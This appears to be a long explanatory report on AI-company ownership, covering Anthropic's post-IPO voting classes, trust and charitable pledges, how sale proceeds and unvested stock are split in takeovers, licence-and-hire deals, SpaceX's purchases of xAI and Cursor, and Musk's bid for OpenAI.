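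#### The earlier 85% rule

Before the new structure, holders of 85% of shareholder votes could reportedly remove the trust's power, so anyone with more than 15% could block the removal. The prospectus shows that the founders held about a quarter of Class A shares before the IPO. If votes had followed those holdings, the founders could have protected the trust by themselves, but they would have needed the support of many outside investors to abolish it.

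Under the new arrangement, the founders and staff can remove the trust if they agree with each other, and those investors have no say. The old rule would also have required almost everyone else who held votes to agree.

Some people who worry about AI safety had a different objection to the old rule. They feared that an activist investor could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, replace Anthropic's managers with people who cared only about profit, and sell once the price had risen. They were also uneasy about Amazon's and Google's large stakes. One suggestion was to give each shareholder votes equal to the square root of their shares. Someone with a million shares would then have 1,000 votes and someone with 10,000 would have 100, a ratio of ten to one instead of a hundred to one.

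Anthropic addressed the same worry more simply. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, and an activist who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of general votes. The new rule is a clear improvement for anyone who mainly fears outside investors, but worse than the old one for anyone who thinks the trust should restrain the founders and staff.

#### Musk's position at SpaceX

The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's IPO concentrated voting power in Elon Musk's hands, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven people. A chief executive who controls most of a company's votes can normally replace any director who tries to dismiss him, so Musk doesn't face the same kind of restraint.

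Amodei has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. Even if his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, always votes with him, they need two more founders for a majority. Without the staff's help, none of the founders can remove the directors the trust elected. If Musk made a terrible decision about safety, SpaceX's other shareholders could do little except sell their shares.

The seven founders may be less independent of one another than they look, though. They left OpenAI together, have worked together for more than five years and own almost equal amounts of stock, so they have plenty of reasons to side with one another in a dispute with outsiders.

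### What the founders, staff and company have pledged

Much of Anthropic's stock is due to go to charity eventually. The founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Staff can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and Anthropic adds more. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of employees take part. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic now adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. If one employee from each group pledged 1,000 shares, charities would get 4,000 shares through the longer-serving employee and 2,000 through the newer one, a difference of $166,000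 at the IPO price.

In October 2026 Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, and it might give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs because of AI. Anthropic said it wouldn't use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund's shares are Class N, so it has no general voting rights.

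These figures convert TechCrunch's estimates, which assumed a price of about $95, to the IPO price:

| Source of the gift | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | about 850 million | $71 billion |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | about 550 million | $46 billion |
| Employees' own pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion |

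Together they come to almost $250 billion, or about 16% of the company counting options and other commitments. Anthropic put the total at roughly 20% in October, before issuing the IPO shares.

Very little of this has reached charities yet. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the outlet that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." Pledges also depend on donors still agreeing with them years later, when the sums may be much larger.

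#### How pledges turn into votes

Thezvi reports that Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. An employee who pledged a million shares would have about a hundred times the votes of one who pledged 10,000. The half of the staff who haven't joined the scheme would have almost no Class E votes.

Class E distributes votes very unequally, favouring early employees, who have the most stock to pledge and the best matching terms. Many of them came from the AI safety community, so they may care more about the mission than the average employee. A recent recruit who worries just as much about safety but has little vested stock would have little influence on a vote to overrule the trust.

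If Anthropic wants its staff to be able to overrule the trust, it makes sense to give the votes to people who have pledged to donate their money rather than to those who want to keep it. This works only if a pledge reduces a person's interest in the share price.

### Whether a pledge removes the profit motive

A pledge reduces what the donor can spend on themselves. A founder with $19.8 billion of stock who gives away 80% keeps about $4 billion. If a safety delay cuts the share price by a fifth, the founder personally loses about $800 million instead of $4 billion.

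But the donor's causes lose the other $3.2 billion, so the donor still has a reason to want a high price, and perhaps a stronger one than a selfish billionaire has. Another $5 billion can hardly improve the life of someone who already has $20 billion, but a donor may think it would do nearly as much good as the previous $5 billion did.

If a charity can save a life for $5,000, a founder who plans to fund it would see a $3.2 billion loss as 640,000 fewer lives saved. That is a much better excuse for rushing a release than wanting more money to spend on themselves.

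The staff match increases this effect. Take a longer-serving employee with 10,000 shares who pledges half of them. They keep 5,000 shares, and charities will get 20,000. If the price falls by a fifth from $83, this is what changes:

| | Employee's own loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $166,000 | $0 |
| Half pledged, with a 3:1 match | $83,000 | $332,000 |

Pledging halves the employee's personal loss from the same fall in price. But an employee who cares as much about the charities' money as their own would count that fall as a loss of $415,000, so they would be more exposed to the share price after pledging than before.

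Donors who count the lives they could save still have reason to be careful, because they must also count the lives an unsafe model might take. In the example, delaying would reduce the founder's donations by enough to save 640,000 lives. If an accident could kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would be worth that loss if it reduced the chance of the accident by more than 0.008 percentage points, or about one in 12,500. A selfish shareholder facing the same 20% fall in price might accept a risk of up to 20% to avoid the delay.

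That huge difference is the best argument for giving votes to people who have pledged their stock. But the difference comes from their concern for other people, and the pledge is only a rough sign of that concern. They also have to estimate the danger honestly. A donor who has already decided which hospitals to fund may find it easier to believe that the risk is one in a million, or that a rival would release a similar model anyway.

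If a donor transfers shares today and the charity sells them tomorrow, neither gains from a later rise in their price. If the donor instead promises to give the shares in five years, both still benefit when the price goes up. Critics who want the pledges to change Anthropic's behaviour should therefore care more about how soon the shares are sold than about the percentage promised.

#### Recipients and the fund acquire a stake too

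A charity that keeps a million donated shares would lose $16.6 million if the share price fell by a fifth from $83. Even a charity that sells immediately may depend on the same donors for its next grant. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. Some of those groups are well placed to criticise Anthropic, and their future budgets may depend on its share price.

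The Public Benefit Fund's terms tie it even more closely to the share price. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above the starting level, the fund may receive another 2% of the shares. TechCrunch put the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. A rise from $124 to $125 could therefore add more than $40 billion to the amount available for public benefit, as the fund would go from 850 million shares worth $105 billion to about 1.19 billion shares worth $149 billion.

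Anthropic's board has to approve the extra shares. The company's stock traded at $126 on 4 December, just over two weeks after the IPO was priced, so the directors may have to decide sooner than they expected. A director who cares deeply about the fund's work has a reason not to announce an expensive safety delay while the price is near a threshold. Setting the fund's size in advance, or linking it to time rather than price, would remove that incentive.

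Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" instead. He owns a competitor and is not a neutral critic, but his suggestion points to a real weakness. Because Anthropic owns the fund, the public has no more control over the fund's money than over the rest of the company.

### What investors give up

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of Class A shares. Investors can't vote the founders out, and the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder. The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations, where investors would normally expect only independent directors.

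Investors also bear part of the cost of Anthropic's giving, because issuing shares to match staff pledges dilutes other shareholders. Some experts raised the same concern about the fund, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*. At the IPO price, the match and the fund were together worth about $116 billion, more than the $92 billion Anthropic raised from the public before fees.

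Most buyers seem to have accepted all this. The IPO price was above the proposed range, and the shares rose on the first day. Google, Nvidia and five other companies also paid $83 a share for Class N stock, the same price the public paid for voting shares. These companies sell Anthropic chips or computing power, or have other business with it, so they had reasons to invest that an ordinary fund didn't. But their purchase suggests that a vote adds little to the price when the founders already have a majority.

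Protecting leaders from shareholders doesn't always protect the public. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, where shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings. The company resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The activists may have understood the company's long-term interests better than its managers did. Anthropic's founders could outvote shareholders who think its models are too dangerous as easily as they could outvote a fund that wants faster growth.

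The best reply is that such shareholders are unusual. Most investors hold stock to make money, and a company that plans to delay profitable models will eventually disappoint them. Insulating the founders and trustees from shareholders makes the public safer if they are more cautious than the average shareholder, but otherwise it removes some of the few people who could object.

### What worries safety-minded critics

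The trust's governing documents aren't public. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Dagens PS, called the trust opaque and noted that it can shape the board and block major changes. The prospectus describes what the Class T share can do, but the trust is supposed to represent humanity, so it ought to publish its rules too, including how the trustees choose their successors and settle disagreements.

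thezvi has a more basic objection, which is that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. A drug company's chief executive and a former chief financial officer may be excellent at checking accounts and appointing managers. It's much less obvious that they would recognise a dangerous flaw in a new model, or overrule Anthropic's own researchers if they suspected one.

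He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He says the company supports an industry-wide slowdown but won't slow down alone, and its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. If he is right, investors have less to fear from the trust and the founders than Anthropic's warnings imply, and the public has less reason to rely on the trust or the founders.

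A defender could answer that a prospectus is a poor guide to what people will do in a crisis, because lawyers write most of it and a company that promised investors it would sacrifice their money might have trouble selling shares. The structure at least makes a costly decision possible. If the founders wanted to delay a model for six months, no outside shareholder could stop them, whereas the managers of an ordinary listed company might lose their jobs for doing the same.

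But the structure doesn't require anyone to make that decision, and it works best when the founders and the trust agree. If only the trust's directors want a delay, founders and staff could vote to overrule them. If only the founders want one, the trust's directors can replace the chief executive. People who have pledged their stock might decide the vote to overrule the directors, and they would be deciding how much their own charities receive.

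The balance will change as founders leave. Once Class F ends, the founders and staff will lose their special votes, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace all of it at one annual election. If someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to The Standard. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so they would offer little protection if the new holder chose directors who cared mainly about the share price.

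## How the price is divided when an AI company is bought

An employee's payout from a takeover depends on more than the headline price. Investors may be paid first, and the buyer may refuse to pay for unvested stock. Some buyers hire only the people they want and leave everyone else at a company that has lost its leaders.

### The order of payment

A company's lenders and other creditors are paid first. Holders of preferred stock then receive their liquidation preference, and holders of common stock split what remains. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of its prospectus, sets out this order for winding up the company. Start-ups' founding documents usually apply the same order to a sale.

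Preferred holders can normally either take the preference or convert to common stock. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI company for preferred stock that converts into 40% of it. Staff own 35% and founders 25%, all in common stock. The company has no debts, and the preference equals the $10 billion invested.

| Sale price | What investors do | Investors get | Staff get | Founders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
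| $8 billion | Keep the preference | $8 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $20 billion | Keep the preference | $10 billion | $5.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| $50 billion | Convert | $20 billion | $17.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

Investors gain by converting only if 40% of the price is more than $10 billion, so the price must be above $25 billion. At $20 billion, they would get $8 billion by converting, so they keep the $10 billion preference. Staff and founders then split the other $10 billion in proportion to their holdings, and staff get 35/60 of it.

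Some preferred stock is "participating", which is worse for staff because investors take their preference and then share in the remainder. In a $20 billion sale, investors would get $14 billion ($10 billion plus 40% of the rest), and staff would get $3.5 billion instead of $5.8 billion. An employee who knows only what percentage they own can't tell which split to expect. At OpenAI, where all holders have the same type of stock, staff would get their percentage at any price.

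### Why investors may accept a price that leaves staff nothing

In this example, investors get the whole price if it is $10 billion or less. If it is between $10 billion and $25 billion, they get $10 billion, and staff and founders get the rest. Investors therefore have no financial reason to spend six months negotiating the price up from $12 billion to $20 billion, although the increase would raise staff payouts from $1.2 billion to $5.8 billion.

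Investors may also want to sell when the company would be worth more, on average, if it stayed independent. Suppose a buyer offers $10 billion. If the company refuses, it is equally likely to be worth $20 billion or $4 billion in two years, when the owners would sell it.

| | Sell now | Carry on, worth $20 billion | Carry on, worth $4 billion | Average if it carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $10 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $7 billion |
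| Staff | $0 | $5.8 billion | $0 | $2.9 billion |
| Founders | $0 | $4.2 billion | $0 | $2.1 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |

The owners as a group would gain $2 billion on average by carrying on, but investors would lose $3 billion. If investors control the board, they will probably take the offer.

The buyer still needs the company's executives to run the business until the sale closes, and often afterwards. An executive who owns 1% of the company in common stock would get nothing for it in the $10 billion sale, but could expect about $83 million on average if the company carried on. If the buyer promises them $100 million, or 1% of the price, to stay for two years, they do better by supporting the sale. An engineer who also holds common stock may get no such offer.

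Retention pay also has a legitimate purpose, since the buyer of an AI company loses much of what it paid for if the best researchers quit. But executives who negotiate their own retention pay along with the sale price have a conflict of interest, because a buyer with a fixed budget can offer them more by paying shareholders less.

### What happens to unvested stock

Suppose the company sells for $50 billion and 40% of the staff's shares haven't vested. Those unvested shares make up 14% of the company and would be worth $7 billion. The buyer could cancel them, replace them with its own shares on the same vesting schedule, or let them vest at once (accelerated vesting).

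| Unvested staff shares | Investors get | Founders get | Staff get at closing | Staff can earn later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | $23.3 billion | $14.5 billion | $12.2 billion | $0 |
| Replaced with the buyer's shares | $20 billion | $12.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Vested at once | $20 billion | $12.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $0 |

The first row is for a deal in which the buyer pays the same $50 billion for fewer shares, so each remaining share is worth about 16% more. If the two sides had instead agreed on a price per share, the buyer would save the $7 billion.

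Cancelling unvested stock gives colleagues conflicting financial interests. Suppose two employees each own 0.01% of the company, worth $5 million, but one has fully vested and the other has just joined. If the buyer cancels unvested shares but pays the same total, the vested employee gets $5.8 million and the newcomer gets nothing. If all the shares vest immediately, each gets $5 million.

At lower prices, investors may not care whether the buyer cancels unvested shares. If the company sold for $20 billion, they would take their $10 billion preference either way. Cancellation would raise the founders' share from $4.2 billion to $5.4 billion and the vested staff's from $3.5 billion to $4.6 billion. Founders often lead the negotiations, so staff with unvested stock have reason to ask what terms their founders are agreeing to.

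The usual compromise is to replace the newcomer's unvested shares with unvested shares in the buyer. The newcomer can still earn $5 million, which gives them a reason to stay. But the value of the award now depends on the buyer's share price, and the newcomer loses any unvested shares if the buyer dismisses them.

Accelerated vesting removes both of those risks once the staff can sell, but it also lets them leave immediately with the full value of their shares. A buyer who fears this may want to spend another $3 billion on new awards and lower its price by that amount. Investors would then lose $1.2 billion, so they may oppose acceleration even though accelerating the existing shares costs them nothing extra.

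Some contracts have "double-trigger" acceleration, which applies only if the company is sold and the buyer then dismisses the employee without good cause, often within a year. This protects employees from losing their unvested stock in layoffs but doesn't pay them to resign. Executives are more likely than junior staff to have the bargaining power to get it.

### In re Trados

The Delaware Court of Chancery has ruled on a sale that left common stockholders with nothing. Trados, a translation-software company, took venture capital in 2000 in the hope of going public. Its investors got preferred stock and put representatives on the board. In July 2005, SDL bought Trados for $60 million in cash and stock, of which preferred stockholders received $52.2 million, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Trados Shareholders Litigation* (2013).

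The rest went to senior managers under a special compensation plan, as Hunton's *Delaware Court Addresses Preferential Treatment of Preferred Stock over Common Stock* explains. Without that plan, common stockholders would have received $2.1 million, according to the summary of the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013). The other figures below were calculated by subtraction.

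| | Without the management plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred holders | $57.9 million | $52.2 million |
| Senior managers, under the plan | $0 | $7.8 million |
| Common holders | $2.1 million | $0 |

The plan cost preferred holders $5.7 million, about a tenth of what they would otherwise have received, and cost common holders the entire $2.1 million they would have received. Preferred holders could still sensibly support it because they may have got a quicker or more certain sale in return, while common holders got nothing in return.

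A common stockholder sued, arguing that the directors had a duty to keep Trados independent and try to create value for the common stock. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster applied Delaware's strictest test, entire fairness, which required the directors to prove that the deal was fair to the common holders. He found that their process was unfair. Most of them had ties to the preferred holders or stood to gain from the management plan, and they had given little separate thought to the common stock.

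The directors won anyway. Laster held that the common stock had no economic value before the sale, so its holders weren't harmed when they received none of the price. The preference grew as unpaid dividends built up, and he didn't believe that Trados's value could grow fast enough to exceed it. He therefore put the fair value of a common share at zero.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* (Noked, 2013), the directors' own lawyers call sales like this common among venture-backed companies. In these sales, the preferred holders have representatives on the board and take all the proceeds, but get less than their full preference.

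Staff in the earlier $10 billion example would have a better case than Trados's common holders did. Their stock would be worth $2.9 billion on average if the company carried on, and a court might hold that a fair deal had to pay them something for it. An AI start-up whose revenue doubles every few months could hardly claim, as Trados could, that it had no realistic chance of becoming worth more than its preference. But the directors would produce gloomier forecasts than the staff's, and the judge would have to decide which to believe. Employees could also wait years for an uncertain payment, since the Trados ruling came eight years after the sale.

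### Deals that take the people and leave the company

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key people without buying the start-up. Large technology companies have used these deals partly because they can close faster than a merger and may avoid the usual review by competition authorities.

A licence deal, unlike a sale, does not require anyone to buy employees' shares. Terms that apply to a sale, such as the order of payment or a promise of accelerated vesting, may not apply to a licence. The start-up receives a fee, and its board decides how much to pass on.

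Suppose a buyer is willing to spend $20 billion on the company in the first example. If it bought the whole company, investors would get $10 billion, staff $5.8 billion and founders $4.2 billion. If it instead paid a $10 billion licence fee and offered another $10 billion in pay to the founders and 40 researchers, investors could still collect their $10 billion from the fee. The founders could get much more than $4.2 billion. The rest of the staff would hold stock in a company without cash, founders or leading researchers.

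These are five of the best-known deals, with the sums that the press reported at the time:

| Buyer and start-up | Sum | People who moved | People who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff | A small team under a new chief executive |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Most staff, at a company without its founders |
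| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% stake | The chief executive and a few others | Nearly everyone |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | About 210 people |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | The founder, the president and about 90% of staff | A small team running a cloud business |

Microsoft made a $650 million deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, four months after offering to hire OpenAI's staff. Most of the money was a licence fee, which Inflection used to pay its investors. They reportedly got back a little more than they had put in. Investors had valued the company at about $4 billion the previous year. A deal that barely repays investors usually leaves little for common stock, so the employees who moved to Microsoft probably gained more from its job offers than from their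 old shares.

Character.AI's shareholders did much better. About $2.5 billion of Google's money went to buying them out, at roughly two and a half times the company's valuation the year before. The New York Times reported that Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, stood to make between $750 million and $1 billion. Much of this was his share of the price, since he owned a large part of the company, but he also got a senior job at Google, while most of his colleagues stayed at Character.AI.

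#### Windsurf's three buyers

The terms can change quickly, as they did at Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. OpenAI had agreed to buy the whole company for $3 billion, but the deal fell through in July 2025 when OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired. Within hours, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a licence and to hire about 40 employees, including the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and his co-founder, Douglas Chen. The other 210 or so employees, who had expected OpenAI to buy their stock, still held it after the founders left.

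TechCrunch reported that about half of Google's money went to Windsurf's investors and half to pay packages for the 40 people Google hired. The packages averaged about $30 million each, though the founders got a large part of the total. Some recent Windsurf recruits who did not move to Google reportedly got nothing.

Three days later Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought what was left for an estimated $250 million to $300 million in its own stock. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, offered every remaining employee full accelerated vesting. Even if all the stock went to them, they would get an average of only $1.2 million to $1.4 million each, in shares of another private company that they couldn't easily sell.

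The offer was still valuable. Three weeks later Cognition laid off 30 people and offered buyouts to the nearly 200 who remained. On an ordinary vesting schedule, those laid off would have forfeited most of their awards. Cognition could be generous about vesting partly because it didn't need all of these employees to stay.

#### Scale AI and Groq

Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, doesn't quite fit the definition, because Meta bought 49% of the company instead of a licence. But the main purpose seems to have been to hire Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, to run Meta's new AI lab. Scale paid the money out to its shareholders, including staff with vested equity, and they kept their stock as well. Staff whose equity hadn't vested got none of the money. About a month later Scale cut some 200 jobs, 14% of its workforce, so some of the staff who had missed the payout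 also lost the chance to finish vesting.

Nvidia's deal with Groq, a chip designer, was the largest of the five, and staff did well from it. Axios reported that Groq's shareholders would receive about 85% of their money immediately and the rest during 2026. Employees who joined Nvidia got cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock for their unvested ones. Those with less than a year's service didn't have to complete the usual first year before any shares vested. Employees who stayed at Groq were also paid for their vested shares and received a stake in the remaining business.

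Groq's employees were in a better position than Windsurf's because Nvidia wanted nearly all of them, while Google wanted only about one in six Windsurf employees. A licence-and-hire deal can pay staff just as a purchase would, but employees the buyer doesn't want depend on the founders and directors to negotiate for them, and the founders may be leaving.

### SpaceX, xAI and a price paid in shares

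A buyer can also pay with its own stock. The exchange ratio is the number of the buyer's shares that sellers get for each of theirs. When SpaceX took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 2 February 2026, the ratio was 0.1433, so someone with 10,000 xAI shares received 1,433 SpaceX shares.

The exchange ratio of 0.1433 SpaceX shares per xAI share came from dividing the value of an xAI share, $75.46, by that of a SpaceX share, $526.59. If the companies had doubled both values, xAI's shareholders would have received the same number of SpaceX shares. In a merger paid entirely in shares, the value of the sellers' company relative to the buyer's therefore matters more to the sellers than its headline value.

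Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* put their valuations shortly before the deal at $800 billion and $230 billion. Although both valuations rose, xAI's share of the combined total fell from about 22% to 20%, so its shareholders received slightly less of the merged company than the earlier valuations would have given them.

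SpaceX's shareholders might say they still overpaid. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. After the merger, a rocket engineer who had owned 0.01% of SpaceX owned about 0.008% of the combined company, which included xAI.

Nobody at xAI bargained independently of Musk. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) records that xAI's sole director approved the merger, and Musk was on xAI's board until SpaceX acquired it. He was also SpaceX's chairman and chief executive, and SpaceX's directors approved the terms unanimously. Under Nevada law, xAI shareholders who hadn't consented could refuse the SpaceX shares and demand the fair value of their stock in cash, but they would then have had to argue over that value.

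#### What xAI's staff received

Unlike outside investors, staff could take $75.46 a share in cash instead of SpaceX shares for any vested stock. They had until 27 February to decide. Staff with vested options could take the difference between $75.46 and their exercise price.

Unvested xAI stock units became SpaceX units on the same vesting schedule, with no cash alternative. SpaceX converted options so that their value didn't change. An option to buy 10,000 xAI shares at $20 became an option to buy 1,433 SpaceX shares at $139.57, and both were worth about $554,600 at the merger prices. The merger itself didn't speed up anyone's vesting.

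The cash option suited staff who doubted Musk's plans or wanted money to buy a house. Staff with unvested stock had to stay to earn it, and they could be laid off before it vested. Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor* reports that Musk's AI business had carried out a series of job cuts and restructurings.

#### What the listing did to the value

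SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May 2026, so the employee with 10,000 vested xAI shares who chose stock now had 7,165 SpaceX shares. SpaceX went public the next month at $135 a share, the price in SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). The stock peaked at $211 within days, then lost roughly half of that by early August, Fortune (2026) reported. Before tax, the employee's choices were worth:

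| Choice and date | Price per SpaceX share, after the split | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, February | – | $754,600 |
| Shares, at the merger price | $105.32 | $754,600 |
| Shares, at the June IPO price | $135 | $967,275 |
| Shares, at the June peak | $211 | $1.51 million |
| Shares, early August | About $105 | About $750,000 |

Six months later, after a record-breaking listing, the employee who took shares had almost as much as the one who took cash. Most holders couldn't have sold at the peak, because SpaceX's first lock-up release didn't come until August. The employee who took cash missed the chance of a larger gain, but had been able to spend or invest the money since the spring.

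The choice was valuable to staff however they used it. They had more than three weeks after the merger closed to compare the two offers, and could split their holdings between them. Outside investors had to accept SpaceX shares unless they went through the fair-value process.

### How Cursor's staff fared

SpaceX bought Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. The sale closed on 14 August 2026. The price was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued the company in November 2025, so they had no reason to use a liquidation preference. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), both common and preferred shareholders received SpaceX stock.

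The terms protected the sellers from a fall in SpaceX's share price before closing. The two companies fixed the value at $60 billion, rather than fixing the exchange ratio, and set the number of shares by SpaceX's average price over the last seven trading days. In June, Fortune (2026) calculated that $60 billion would buy about 312 million SpaceX shares. By closing, SpaceX had to allocate 391 million shares for Cursor's outstanding stock and vested units alone.

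That protection came at the expense of SpaceX's existing shareholders, including former xAI staff who had kept their stock. Their stock had already lost value when the share price fell, and because of the fall SpaceX also had to give up a larger part of the company to pay for Cursor.

The treatment of Cursor's staff awards was much like that of xAI's. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, gives these figures from SpaceX's closing filing:

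| What Cursor's holders had | What they got |
|---|---|
| Common and preferred shares | 389.3 million SpaceX shares |
| Vested stock units | 1.75 million SpaceX shares, before tax |
| Unvested stock units | About 29.1 million SpaceX units, still unvested |
| Options | About 44.4 million SpaceX options |

The 29.1 million unvested units kept their vesting terms, so the sale didn't generally accelerate vesting. Dividing $60 billion by all the shares, units and options gives about $129 each, ignoring what option holders must pay to exercise. At that price the unvested units were worth about $3.8 billion, and SpaceX could use them to keep Cursor's engineers without new awards. The calculation also suggests that SpaceX's shares had recovered somewhat since early August, in which case the xAI staff who chose stock would again be better off than if they had taken the cash offer.

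If SpaceX had promised a fixed 312 million shares in June, the package would have been worth only about $40 billion at $129 a share. Cursor's staff were much better off with a fixed value, but once the sale closed, their wealth moved with SpaceX's share price.

Before the merger agreement was signed, some stockholders who worked for Cursor accepted tighter terms in what SpaceX's filing calls "Revest Agreements". Contracts with that name usually put stock that people have already earned on a new vesting schedule, so that they lose it if they leave too soon. Buyers typically ask this of founders and a few senior engineers, who own the most vested stock and could otherwise leave without losing it. Business Standard reports that the sale would make Cursor's co-founders billionaires, but any of them who signed such an agreement may have to keep working for Musk to collect the full amount.

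## Takeover bids, large investors and who can refuse them

Cursor's founders and investors agreed to SpaceX's offer, but some buyers approach companies whose leaders don't want to sell, and others want only part of a company. What staff gain or lose depends on what the buyer is paying for and who receives the money.

### What an investor can buy

| Purchase | Who receives the money | Who can usually refuse | What changes for staff |
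|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | The company | The board | They own a smaller percentage of a company with more cash |
| Existing shares | The holders who sell | Each holder, and often the company if it is private | Sellers get cash, and nobody's percentage is diluted |
| Control | The holders who sell | The board, or whoever has most of the votes | The new owner can replace the company's leaders |
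| A nonprofit's interest | The nonprofit | The nonprofit's board, while state attorneys general can object | Staff get none of the price but may get a new owner |

Selling new shares to an investor doesn't necessarily reduce the value of employees' stock. Suppose an AI company is worth $900 billion and an investor pays $100 billion for new shares. The company is then worth $1 trillion, including the cash. An employee's 0.01% stake shrinks to 0.009% but is still worth $90 million.

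The employee does lose if the board sells the shares too cheaply. If the board had priced them as though the company were worth only $400 billion, the investor would own 20% of it. The employee would then own 0.008% of a $1 trillion company, or $80 million, and the $10 million the employee lost would go to the investor.

Capital Brief reports that Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake worth about $135 billion, and would have held 32.5% if OpenAI's recent funding rounds had not diluted it. A 32.5% stake would be worth the same amount if OpenAI were worth about $415 billion, so dilution cost Microsoft money only if OpenAI would have been worth more than that without the new investors' cash.

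A change of control can hurt staff even at a good price. Suppose an employee has $2 million of vested shares and receives another $1.5 million of stock a year, OpenAI's average in 2025. A buyer who pays 30% above the current price gives them an extra $600,000. If the buyer then halves new awards, the employee loses $750,000 a year and is worse off within ten months. A former employee with the same shares keeps the full $600,000 gain because they receive no new awards.

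The new owner may also replace the chief executive or abandon the company's mission, and control can pass to someone else when the owner dies. Altman testified that when Musk wanted complete control of OpenAI's planned for-profit business in 2017, the other co-founders asked what would happen when Musk died. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman recalled Musk suggesting that he might pass control to his children.

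### The Musk group's offer for OpenAI

In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors that included xAI tried to buy OpenAI's operating assets from the nonprofit that controlled them. Their letter of intent offered $97.375 billion in cash and set a deadline of 10 May, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*. They wanted to inspect OpenAI's records and speak to some of its staff first, and they left the final price open to negotiation.

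The money would have gone to the charity. OpenAI's staff would have received none of it, but they would have been working for the owner of a competitor.

Altman refused at once, and the board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. "OpenAI is not for sale," its chairman, Bret Taylor, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). The board's lawyer, William Savitt, wrote that the proposal was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*.

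By then Musk's lawyers had told a court that the group would withdraw its offer if OpenAI dropped its plan to become a for-profit company. Savitt replied that this condition made the offer "in fact not a bid at all", according to The Star's *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer* (2025). The condition suggests Musk cared at least as much about stopping the conversion as about owning OpenAI. But it also fits his stated view that the charity should keep its assets or, failing that, be paid full price for them.

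#### Whether the offer raised the nonprofit's price

Newsday explained that OpenAI would have to buy out the nonprofit's assets before it could become more fully for-profit. OpenAI's other owners, including its staff, would in effect be the buyers, because they would own whatever the nonprofit didn't receive. They would gain from a low valuation of the nonprofit's interest, but a $97.4 billion cash offer made a low valuation harder to defend.

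Suppose the reorganised company was worth $300 billion and paid the nonprofit in stock, and an employee was due 0.01% of whatever was left for the other holders.

| Value placed on the nonprofit's interest | Nonprofit's percentage | Left for other holders | Employee's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 13.3% | $260 billion | $26 million |
| $97.4 billion | 32.5% | $202.6 billion | $20.3 million |

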